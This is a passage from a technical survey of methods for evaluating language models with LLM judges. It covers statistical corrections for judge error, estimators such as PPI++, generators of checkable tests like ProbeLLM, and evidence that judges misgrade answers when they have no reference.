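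If the sample has too few wrong answers, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether models recommended items that were really in a catalogue. For its film catalogue, people had found only three recommendations outside the catalogue, so the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations with customer-transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When a judge reports no failures, the formula gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates, because it can only rescale the failures the judge reports.

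### When human labels alone do better

An evaluator who has to pay for labels anyway could ignore the judge and report the share of labelled answers that are right. With m randomly chosen answers, this estimate has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m, where θ is the true share of right answers.

To compare it with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, suppose the same m labels serve as the calibration sample and the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers. About mθ of the labelled answers are right and m(1 − θ) are wrong. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both q, the variance of the corrected estimate simplifies to q(1 − q)/[m(2q − 1)²]. Correction is then more precise only if

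θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

The left side is largest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 1/4, so the judge must at least satisfy 4q(1 − q) < (2q − 1)². Because 4q(1 − q) is the same as 1 − (2q − 1)², this becomes (2q − 1)² > 1/2, and therefore

q > 1/2 + 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.854

A judge less accurate than this never beats human labels alone under this method, however many answers it grades. The threshold is higher for models that are usually right. By the same inequality, q must exceed 0.929 if the tested model is 90% accurate, and 0.958 if it is 95% accurate. The judge must always be more accurate at judging than such a model is at answering, which is hard to achieve when testing the best models.

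Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against this condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None met it, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. Both benchmarks measure which answer people prefer, and people disagree about that more than about whether an answer is factually correct. Judges may therefore do better on factual answers, and newer models may also do better.

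The correction removed nearly all of the bias on Chatbot Arena, but the noise it added sometimes hurt the rankings more than the bias had. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate over 100 random splits, using 10% of the comparisons as the calibration sample. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the corrected scores gave the exact true order in 37% of splits, while the raw scores never did. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the raw scores gave the exact order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. Correction improved the GPT-4.1 ranking only once 40% of the comparisons had labels.

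### More efficient ways to use the labels

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the labelled sample only to measure the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of labelled answers that were right, although in a random sample that share is itself a good estimate of accuracy. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does use that share. It takes the judge's score on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones. For example, a judge might accept 84% of the unlabelled answers. If it also accepts 168 of 200 labelled answers and people accept 180, its score on the sample is 6 points too low. The PPI estimate is then 84% plus 6 points, or 90%.

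A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

θ̂ = (share of labelled answers that are right) + λ(judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

The bracketed term measures how much easier or harder the labelled sample happened to be than the rest, according to the judge's verdicts. The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

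*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the variance of each estimator. The table applies these formulas to the running example, with a true accuracy of 90%, 200 randomly chosen labels and 10,000 other verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.5 points |
| PPI | ±4.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
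| PPI++ | ±3.6 points |

Only PPI++ gives a better estimate than using the human labels alone, and the gain is small, since the 10,000 verdicts are worth about 60 extra human labels. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites a general limit from Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, which is that a judge can multiply the value of each label by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. In this example ρ² is about 0.24, so the limit is 1.3. Halving the number of labels needed would require ρ above 0.7.

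The threshold of 0.854 is therefore specific to the Rogan-Gladen estimator, not a general minimum for a useful judge. At that threshold, when the tested model is right half the time, Rogan-Gladen is only as precise as using the human labels alone, while PPI++ is as precise as using twice as many human labels.

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++, with the best λ, is as precise in large samples as any standard method can be with two-way verdicts, and that Rogan-Gladen is less precise than even plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with people's votes revealed for a tenth of the comparisons, or 40 to 50 votes per pair. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

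| Method | Width of interval (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |

An interval 0.96 wide rules out almost nothing. This was a hard case for any method, because the judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and there were few labels. A standard calculation from the 40 to 50 votes alone gives an interval about 0.25 wide, which suggests that using the judge did not narrow the interval here, even with the best methods.

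### Certifying that failures are below a limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hypothesis test for this. It starts by assuming that the failure rate is at least α, and certifies the model only if the verdicts make that assumption implausible.

Feng and colleagues code a failure as 1. What they call the judge's true positive rate is therefore its specificity in the terms used here, and their false positive rate is 1 minus its sensitivity. After conversion, a model whose true failure rate is exactly α has an expected reported rate of

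α′ = (1 − q1) + (q0 + q1 − 1)α

The test subtracts a safety margin from α′ to allow for chance in both the verdicts and the estimated error rates. Suppose the limit is 20% and the judge's rates of 0.7 and 0.9 are estimated from 100 wrong and 100 right answers respectively, so α′ is 22%. With 10,000 verdicts and a 5% risk of certifying a model exactly at the limit, the margin lowers the passing threshold to 17.7%. A model with a true failure rate of about 13% then has an even chance of passing. If the evaluator instead tested 200 random human labels directly, a model with a true failure rate of about 15% would have an even chance, so using this judge makes certification harder.

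A better judge reverses that result, and Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which it does. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, their test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but tests based on PPI usually had more power. They accept the lower power because their method shows which of the judge's error rates is the problem, which helps the evaluator choose a judge. They also find a large gap between every practical method and an ideal test that knows the error rates exactly, so most of the lost power comes from estimating those rates with few labels. The promised 5% risk is approximate because it relies on formulas that can fail when the calibration sample is tiny or failures are rare.

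### Limiting the error rates to plausible values

Maximum likelihood is another way to combine the two sources. It finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. With few labels, it can produce implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Minghe Shen and colleagues at University College London and Google DeepMind prevent this by restricting each rate to a range. They use the labelled answers to calculate an interval that contains the rate with 75% probability. If people have found 20 wrong answers and the judge caught 14 of them, the estimate of its specificity is restricted to between roughly 0.57 and 0.79.

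On the toxic-comment and unsafe-reply data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The improvement comes from accepting a small bias in return for less noise. If the imposed rates are wrong, the bias doesn't disappear as more data arrive, so an unrestricted method eventually does better. Shen and colleagues also compare the bias caused by errors in each rate. They too code failure as 1, so their rates need the same conversion. When 5% of answers are wrong, an error in the assumed sensitivity biases the failure rate 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed specificity, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. Their proofs cover only fixed error rates, not ranges estimated from the same labels.

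### Do the error rates carry over?

All of these corrections need labels that are informative about the answers the judge grades alone. PPI and maximum likelihood, as described above, assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the test suite. The Rogan-Gladen estimator remains valid even if the share of right answers differs between the calibration sample and the suite, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it mainly for this reason, despite its wide intervals, since evaluators often want to reuse old labels.

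*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, confirms the advantage. Its researchers varied the share of right answers in the calibration sample from 30% to 70%, while the share in the test set stayed near 51%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by less than 0.7 points on average, while their own was off by 14 points at either extreme. When the two shares matched, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen. But the experiment changed only the balance of right and wrong answers, so the judge's error rates should have stayed the same.

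They do change in real data. In the recommendation study, the judge's overall error rate was 2.3% on the film catalogue, 7.5% on Yelp listings and 21.8% on Amazon products. Overall error rates can differ just because one set has more wrong answers than another. J doesn't depend on that balance, but it also varies a great deal. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. On answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.40 in maths and 0.09 in biology. An evaluator who had labelled only maths answers would have greatly overrated the judge in biology.

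J also depended on which model wrote the answers. In biology, it was 0.38 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, four times its value for Gemma 3. Fiedler estimated how much more accurate Gemma 3 was than Qwen 2.5, once using error rates shared between the models and once using separate labels for each.

| Method | Maths | Biology | 95% interval, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 points | +4.8 points | |
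| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma 3 was better at biology, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and correcting with shared error rates nearly tripled the apparent deficit. Nothing in the interval indicated a problem. In maths, too, correction with shared rates moved the estimate further from the truth. This happens because the formula divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates along with the real signal. PPI++ did best but still overstated the biology difference. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ does not remove the need for labels from the model being judged, because the only λ that removes the bias from borrowed labels is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen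 estimator.

He recommends estimating J separately for each tested model and comparing the estimates. A clear difference, as in biology, is a reason not to share error rates between models, but the lack of one doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. In maths the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, yet shared rates still gave a wrong result with high confidence.

### Why a search for failures is a hard case

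The judge's error rates can change on generated suites for several reasons. Many of these suites move towards harder questions, on which wrong answers may be less obvious. Suppose an evaluator measures q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 on ordinary questions, but the judge catches only half of the wrong answers on the harder suite. If the true failure rate on that suite is 50%, the judge reports 30%, and the correction raises this to just 33%.

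A search that uses the judge's verdicts to find failures can cause the opposite error. It favours questions whose answers the judge rejects, and some of those answers are right, so the judge rejects a larger share of right answers in the finished suite than in the calibration sample. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong, and sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while specificity stays at 0.7. The judge's verdicts then give a failure rate of 25%, and the corrected rate is also 25%. An evaluator who sees only verdicts can't tell which of these changes has happened, or how far they offset each other.

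A change in the tested model can have a similar effect. Li studied 35 coding agents on 250 real software issues, where running the project's tests shows whether a fix works. The judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, and the pattern appeared again in a later check with different agents on the same issues. Li then compared new versions of agents with old ones, correcting the judges' verdicts with error rates from the old version. This raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase is probably noise, since dividing by a small J magnifies chance errors even when the rates are stable. But for all three judges, Li also rejected the hypothesis that the judge's error rates were the same for every agent after accounting for the task and the outcome.

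### Correcting within strata

The proposed reply is to stop assuming a single pair of error rates. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the answers into groups, or strata, by some feature that affects the judge, such as length. The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity in each stratum, corrects each stratum separately, and averages the results:

θ̂ = Σ wₖ (pₖ + q0ₖ − 1)/(q0ₖ + q1ₖ − 1)

Here wₖ is the share of the test suite in stratum k, and the other symbols have their earlier meanings within that stratum.

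Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on all questions, but a specificity of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. The tested model wrongly answers 20% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. The calibration sample is half easy and half hard, while the generated suite is 80% hard.

| Method | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 29% |
| One correction for the whole suite | 37% |
| Correction within strata | 44% |
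| True rate | 44% |

The method works here because the strata capture everything that changed. In practice the evaluator has to stratify by a feature that is visible for every answer, and difficulty usually isn't. Shen and colleagues used the judge's own confidence, which is always available, and their stratified version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, compared with 9% without strata. But their labelled and unlabelled answers came from the same source, so the result shows that strata make estimates more precise, not whether they protect against a shift to harder questions. Lee and colleagues present their version as an extension and don't test it on real data.

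Stratifying also leaves few labels in each stratum. If 10% of answers are wrong, 200 random labels divided evenly among four strata include only about five wrong answers in each, hardly more than the three that produced the film catalogue's negative rates. If the search finds a kind of failure that is missing from the calibration sample, the old labels can't show how the judge handles it, however they are divided.

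The safest course is to label a random sample of the finished suite, separately for each tested model. The judge's error rates on the sample and the suite then match by design, and PPI++ becomes the natural choice. Without such a sample, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 suitable labelled answers for each of the two systems it compared, and the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points. It had another 288 labelled answers but rejected them for PPI because nothing supported the assumption that the judge's errors would carry over.

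Correcting verdicts this way requires new labels whenever the suite or the model changes, and using a judge may only slightly reduce how many are needed. When Li combined judges' verdicts with 80 freshly labelled tasks to compare two versions of an agent, the interval was only 5% narrower than with the labels alone.

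## The case for generating only tests with checkable answers

An answer key, unlike the labels used for correction, can be reused when the tested model changes. Once someone has confirmed that the thousandth prime number is 7,919, a program can grade any model's answer to that question. Supporters of checkable tests therefore want evaluators to put their effort into the questions, and to generate only those whose answers a program or a trusted source can confirm.

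They also argue that a failure is hard to interpret without an answer key. When the judge rejects an answer, the tested model may have made a mistake, the judge may have rejected a right answer, or the question may have no right answer. Running more tests doesn't show which of these happened, but a confirmed answer rules out the last two. Discarding uncheckable questions loses little, since a generator can always write more.

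The simplest way to get a checkable question is to start from the answer. A program can pick two numbers, multiply them, and then write the question. *AutoGym* (2026) does something similar for AI agents. It starts from a solution and builds the task, the software environment and the checking programs together from it. A generator can also write the question first and then use tools to establish the answer, as *ProbeLLM* does.

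### How ProbeLLM builds and checks a test

*ProbeLLM*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for groups of related questions that a model gets wrong. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of options and spends more effort on the branches that have given better results. Each point in the tree is a completed test with a question, its reference answer, the tested model's answer, and a pass-or-fail result.

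The search starts from questions in an existing benchmark that the model got wrong. In each round, the program first chooses between Macro search, which looks for failures on new topics, and Micro search, which looks for more failures close to a known one. It then moves down the tree, at each level choosing the test v with the highest value of

E(v)/N(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

N(v) is the number of new tests already generated from v, E(v) is how many of those the model failed, and u is the test one level up. The first part of the score is higher for tests that have led to many failures, and the second is higher for tests that the search has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose β is 0.5 and N(u) is 20. A test that led to 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.87, and one that led to 1 failure in 2 tries scores 1.11, so the program tries the second.

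A language model then writes a new question. In Macro search, the program groups the existing questions by similarity, gives the model a typical question from each group, and prompts it to write about something different. In Micro search, the model changes a detail of the chosen question, such as a name.

The new question must have a well-defined answer, which the writing model can establish by running Python code for calculations and searching the web for facts. If its code fails, the model gets the error message and can try again up to three times, after which the program discards the question. Once the tested model answers, *ProbeLLM* still uses a judge, GPT-5.2, but gives it the reference answer for comparison. The program then updates the counts E and N along the path.

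Finally, the program groups similar failures, and a language model describes what each group has in common. The language model's input includes typical failures from the group and failures from the group's edge, paired with the most similar questions that the tested model got right. These pairs show where the weakness stops. One group involved 32-bit arithmetic, where a small error in an early step made the final value wrong.

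### What ProbeLLM found

*ProbeLLM* compares its method with two earlier ones on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. AutoDetect has a model sort failures into topics and write harder questions on each. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a question to get a worse answer. The table gives the share of generated questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong.

| Benchmark that supplied the first questions | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
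|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

*ProbeLLM* had the highest error rate in every row. The researchers include PAIR only as a reference point, because it was designed to get around safety rules. *ProbeLLM* also found more kinds of failure than the original benchmarks did. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it found 10 groups of failures, compared with 4 for the benchmarks.

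A generator could produce a high error rate just by writing bad questions, so the human audit is stronger evidence than the error rate. Five annotators judged 93.6% of the sampled questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and they judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They rated *ProbeLLM*'s questions above those of both earlier methods and agreed with GPT-5.2's grading in every sampled case.

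Grading against the key was thus nearly free of error, but some of the keys were wrong, and wrong keys matter more for stronger models. In another experiment, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its tests on average. If 6.4% of those tests had wrong keys and the model answered all of them correctly, more than a fifth of its recorded failures would be due to wrong keys.

The results also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, but 46% of those from Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% and 56%, respectively. Llama may have found more real weaknesses, but it may also have written more faulty answer keys. The published audit doesn't break its figures down by the model that wrote the tests.

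Some of the questions are also harder to check than the method's description suggests. One of the paper's examples asks for a database design for a public library, with a justification. Many designs would be right, so the judge has to decide whether each difference from the reference matters. In this case the tested model had made a real mistake, because it stored authors' names in two places, where they could become inconsistent.

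### Judges as advisers

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that, as a general rule, a judge's verdict should count as advice and fixed checks should determine the outcome. The argument is based on several months of running systems that review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code. In these systems, one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and the system keeps the highest-scoring versions.

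The judges made serious mistakes. One gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions didn't improve its exact agreement with the reference scores, which went from 46% to 43%. Agreement rose to 52% only when Wahi made the judge give its reasons before its score.

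In Wahi's system, a language model reviews each proposed change, but it can't approve one that a fixed check has rejected. The checks limit the size of a change, scan it for forbidden instructions and confirm that the output format still works. The system then reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. In about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of these that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

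This is weak evidence for a general rule. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. All the models came from one family, and each pass rate came from a single run. People scored only 15 of the 54 code folders, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this is an example of the problem the paper is about.

Fixed checks also depend on their inputs. In two of the contract suites, a judge decides whether each answer passes, so the final check compares two pass rates that both came from a judge. Other automatic rules failed for reasons unrelated to a judge. One accepted a quotation from a contract only if it overlapped enough with the reference passage, so it rejected correct quotations that left out standard wording. Another replaced unreadable scores with a 3, which happened to be close to the human average, so a broken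 prompt appeared to improve the results. Wahi concedes that fixed rules can't assess meaning and that only judges can do so at scale. This experience supports using a program for whatever a program can decide, a narrower claim than the title suggests.

### Detecting errors without a key

Some errors in computer programs can be detected automatically even when nobody knows the right output. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, have a model write several programs for the same task and run them on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs for an input, at least one must be wrong.

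Let A and B be two programs that the model writes independently, x a randomly generated input, and f the correct function. Valentin and colleagues define the incoherence I and the error E as

I = P(A(x) ≠ B(x)) and E = P(A(x) ≠ f(x))

The two programs can disagree only if A is wrong or B is wrong. Each has probability E of being wrong, so the probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed 2E. Therefore I ≤ 2E, or

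E ≥ I/2

If each input has exactly one right output, two programs that disagree on 12% of inputs have an average error rate of at least 6%, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Correct programs always agree under this assumption, so comparing programs never raises a false alarm. Without it, two correct programs could disagree, for example if the task were to return any prime number above 100 or if its description were ambiguous.

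Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and about 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks where a model's programs made errors, the programs disagreed with each other on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. Valentin and colleagues summarize this as catching about two-thirds of incorrect programs, but a disagreement shows only that at least one of a task's programs is wrong, not which one.

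| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Lower bound on error | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Actual error | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Actual error on tasks with no disagreement | 18.7% | 4.7% |

The actual error was four to five times the lower bound. An evaluator can't fix this by multiplying the bound by some constant, because very different error rates can produce the same incoherence. Suppose 90% of a model's programs are right on some input and the other 10% all make the same mistake. Two random programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If 10% are right and 90% make the same mistake, the probability is again 18%. The bound is 9% in both cases, but the error is 10% in the first and 90% in the second. If every program makes the same mistake, the incoherence is zero even though the error is 100%.

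Sampling more programs reveals more errors but takes more compute. For GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling 50 programs per task instead of 10 raised the detection rate from 72% to 81% and took five times as much compute. Making the model's output more random also raised the detection rate, from 54% at the lowest setting to 81% at the highest.

Incoherence is much better at ranking models than at estimating their error. Ranking the 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how many tasks had errors, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. An evaluator who only needs to compare programming models could therefore do without an answer key, provided no model ranks well merely because it repeats its mistakes more consistently than the others.

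### Faults in generated questions, keys and checkers

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts invalid test questions into three groups, which are questions with ambiguous wording, questions with a wrong answer key, and questions that the grading program mishandles. In one set of questions with wrong keys, the official solutions treated depreciation at a constant percentage rate as if the same amount came off each year.

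Generated questions have such faults too. People audited 150 of the programming tasks that *X-Coder* (2026) generated for training models and found that 10% were poorly defined, 12.7% had a wrong model solution and 12.7% had wrong expected outputs. With that many wrong outputs, a perfect model could appear to fail about one task in eight. But the generator had left 94% of the wrong outputs empty, and a simple filter can remove those. The researchers still warn against treating their automatic verification as proof that a key is right.

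*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write test suites, then filtered out questions that were broken, ambiguous or wrongly keyed. This removed between 3.5% and 14.1% of each model's questions. Models that wrote more broken questions also tended to write suites worse at separating strong models from weak ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many suites look hard because their questions are invalid. Invalid questions are a particular danger for a search like *ProbeLLM*'s, because a question with a wrong key looks like a productive place to search, and its variants may have the same fault.

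Patterns in models' answers can help find bad answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) applied a statistical model of test results to existing benchmarks. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no objectively right answer, compared with 3% of the others. This method leaves people fewer questions to check, but it requires results from many models.

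Ballı's 32-point artefact shows how completely a generation step can fail. The affected generator had a length limit of five tokens, and none of its false answers that he read was well formed. Most were the beginning of a phrase such as the Turkish for "of course", and 12% repeated the true answer, so the judge had to choose between two identical texts. Ballı had noticed that this generator's answers averaged two words while another's averaged about 45, but he found a plausible reason why short answers would confuse the weakest judge.

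Such faults are easier to catch when a program creates the false answers by changing true ones in a fixed way. Ballı set a program to change a number in each of 50 sentences, but deliberately made it skip 20 without reporting it. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 and wrongly flagged none of the others. This fault was easy to find, however. In his original data, the same comparison would have caught only the 12% of false answers that repeated the true one.

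Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items of model-generated text from every combination of generator, language and prompt before calculating anything. If a fault affects a share p of the items, a reader must read ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) of them to have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 13 items for a fault that affects 30% of them, and 70 for one that affects 6.4%, the share of wrong keys in *ProbeLLM*.

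Even with a correct key, a grading program can make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers used in training models. When rule-based checkers accept a maths answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers, because they can miss that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same. On general science questions, they accept just 35% to 58% of right answers. A checker that accepted 90% of right answers and no wrong ones would give a failure rate of 19% for a model that actually fails 10% of the time.

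According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), these checkers reject more right answers from stronger models, because only those models solve the complex questions whose answers the rules fail to recognize. So a checker's error rates can change with the tested model, just as a judge's can. Tests that run a program tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for wrong fixes to real software issues that would still pass the project's tests, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled issues.

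### Tasks that no program can grade

A suite of checkable questions can't give a failure rate for tasks it leaves out. Zheng and colleagues used exact, numerical or symbolic checks wherever they could, but still needed a judge for about 22% of responses because the questions were open-ended or called for structured answers. *ProbeLLM* leaves open-ended tasks to future work. A model that does well on both suites could still write misleading summaries or give bad advice.

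*STELLAR*, the search-based test generator for in-car assistants, instead relies on a judge for part of the grading. A program compares the recommended venue's details, such as cuisine and rating, with the request. The judge scores whether the reply's wording is relevant, concise and clear about what to do next, because no simple rule can decide that. A test counts as a failure if either score is below 0.75.

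Sorokin and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy before relying on it. For the navigation tests, ten people at BMW rated 30 pairs of requests and replies. They agreed only moderately about whether replies were too wordy, so some qualities like this may have no right answer to put in a key. As the judge, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.71 against the majority view. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.76, but GPT-4o-mini was faster and cheaper. For the researchers' tests of whether models give unsafe replies, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 on 1,000 labelled examples from an existing dataset.

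With this judge, *STELLAR* found on average 2.5 times as many failures as other test-generation methods, and up to 4.3 times as many. An F1 score doesn't show how a judge's errors divide between false alarms and false passes, so an evaluator can't use it to correct these counts. The comparison may also favour *STELLAR*, because the judge's scores guided only its search and could have led it to collect more false alarms. The 30 rated navigation replies can't show how often this happened, since GPT-4o-mini wrote them itself and none came from the search. Having people check a random sample of each method's reported failures would show how much of the lead is real.

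## Whether judges recognise wrong answers without a reference

Checking the failures a judge reports reveals its false alarms, but not the wrong answers it passed. Those false passes matter most to evaluators who use verdicts as they are, because they rely on the judge to recognise wrong answers without a reference. Those who favour correcting verdicts and those who favour checkable tests doubt that judges can do this reliably.

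### Judging by plausibility

A judge that can solve a question can compare the answer with its own. Otherwise, it has to rely mostly on whether the answer looks plausible, and wrong answers from capable models usually look plausible too.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. Someone asked an AI assistant what homeowners typically pay to build another storey onto a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages on the subject, but replied that they didn't allow it to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this careful reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

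A simple model shows how this affects a failure rate. Suppose the judge can solve a share k1 of the questions that the tested model got right and k0 of those it got wrong, and that it always judges correctly when it can solve the question. On the other questions, it accepts any answer with probability g, whether the answer is right or wrong. Its sensitivity q1 and specificity q0 are then

q1 = k1 + (1 − k1)g and q0 = k0 + (1 − k0)(1 − g)

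Questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for other models too, so k0 is usually lower than k1. The table uses assumed values of 0.9 for k1, 0.4 for k0, and 20% for the true failure rate.

| Answers accepted when the judge can't tell (g) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 46% | 88% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 70% | 90% | 18% |
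| 10% | 91% | 94% | 92% | 26% |

All three judges are equally able to tell whether an answer is correct, but their reported failure rates range from half the true rate to well above it, depending on how each judge handles answers it can't assess.

### Answering a question and grading it

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a judge's grading depends on its ability to answer the question. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses, and three people labelled each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The researchers left out the 14% without a clear verdict.

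Five of the six models then judged the responses. They could reason step by step before giving a verdict, and each final verdict was the majority of five attempts. The human labels also showed which questions each judge had itself answered correctly.

The table gives the agreement between judges and people as Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. If a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, κ = (a − e)/(1 − e). κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

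| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Same, with human reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Same, with human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with people less on questions it had itself answered wrongly than on those it had answered correctly. On the questions they had got wrong, four of the five judges were close to chance or a little above it. Yi 1.5 34B's agreement differed little between the two groups, but it was low on both. Some of the drop could arise because κ, the measure of agreement, tends to be lower when nearly all the answers in a group are wrong, as they may be on hard questions. But this can't be the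 main cause, because agreement rose sharply when the judges graded the same answers with a reference.

A judge can have respectable average agreement even if it does much worse on questions it answered incorrectly. GPT-4o had answered about 70% of the questions correctly. In a second task, where it chose the correct answer from a pair, its κ was 0.78 on those questions and 0.30 on the others. In balanced pairs, these values correspond to roughly 89% and 65% agreement, so a 70:30 mix would give 82% overall. The judge does worst on the hard questions, where the tested model is most likely to fail.

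Having the judge write its own reference first didn't solve this. On pairs whose question GPT-4o got wrong, GPT-4o's κ as a judge fell from 0.30 without a reference to 0.16 with its own. A reference that a model writes and a person checks is much more useful. On questions GPT-4o answered correctly, the five judges' agreement with people was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers and 0.69 with human-written ones. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers deliberately put errors into the references. Such errors aren't rare. Of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

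Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, also found, across three languages, that judges gave too much credit to incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels.

### A current judge with and without the answer key

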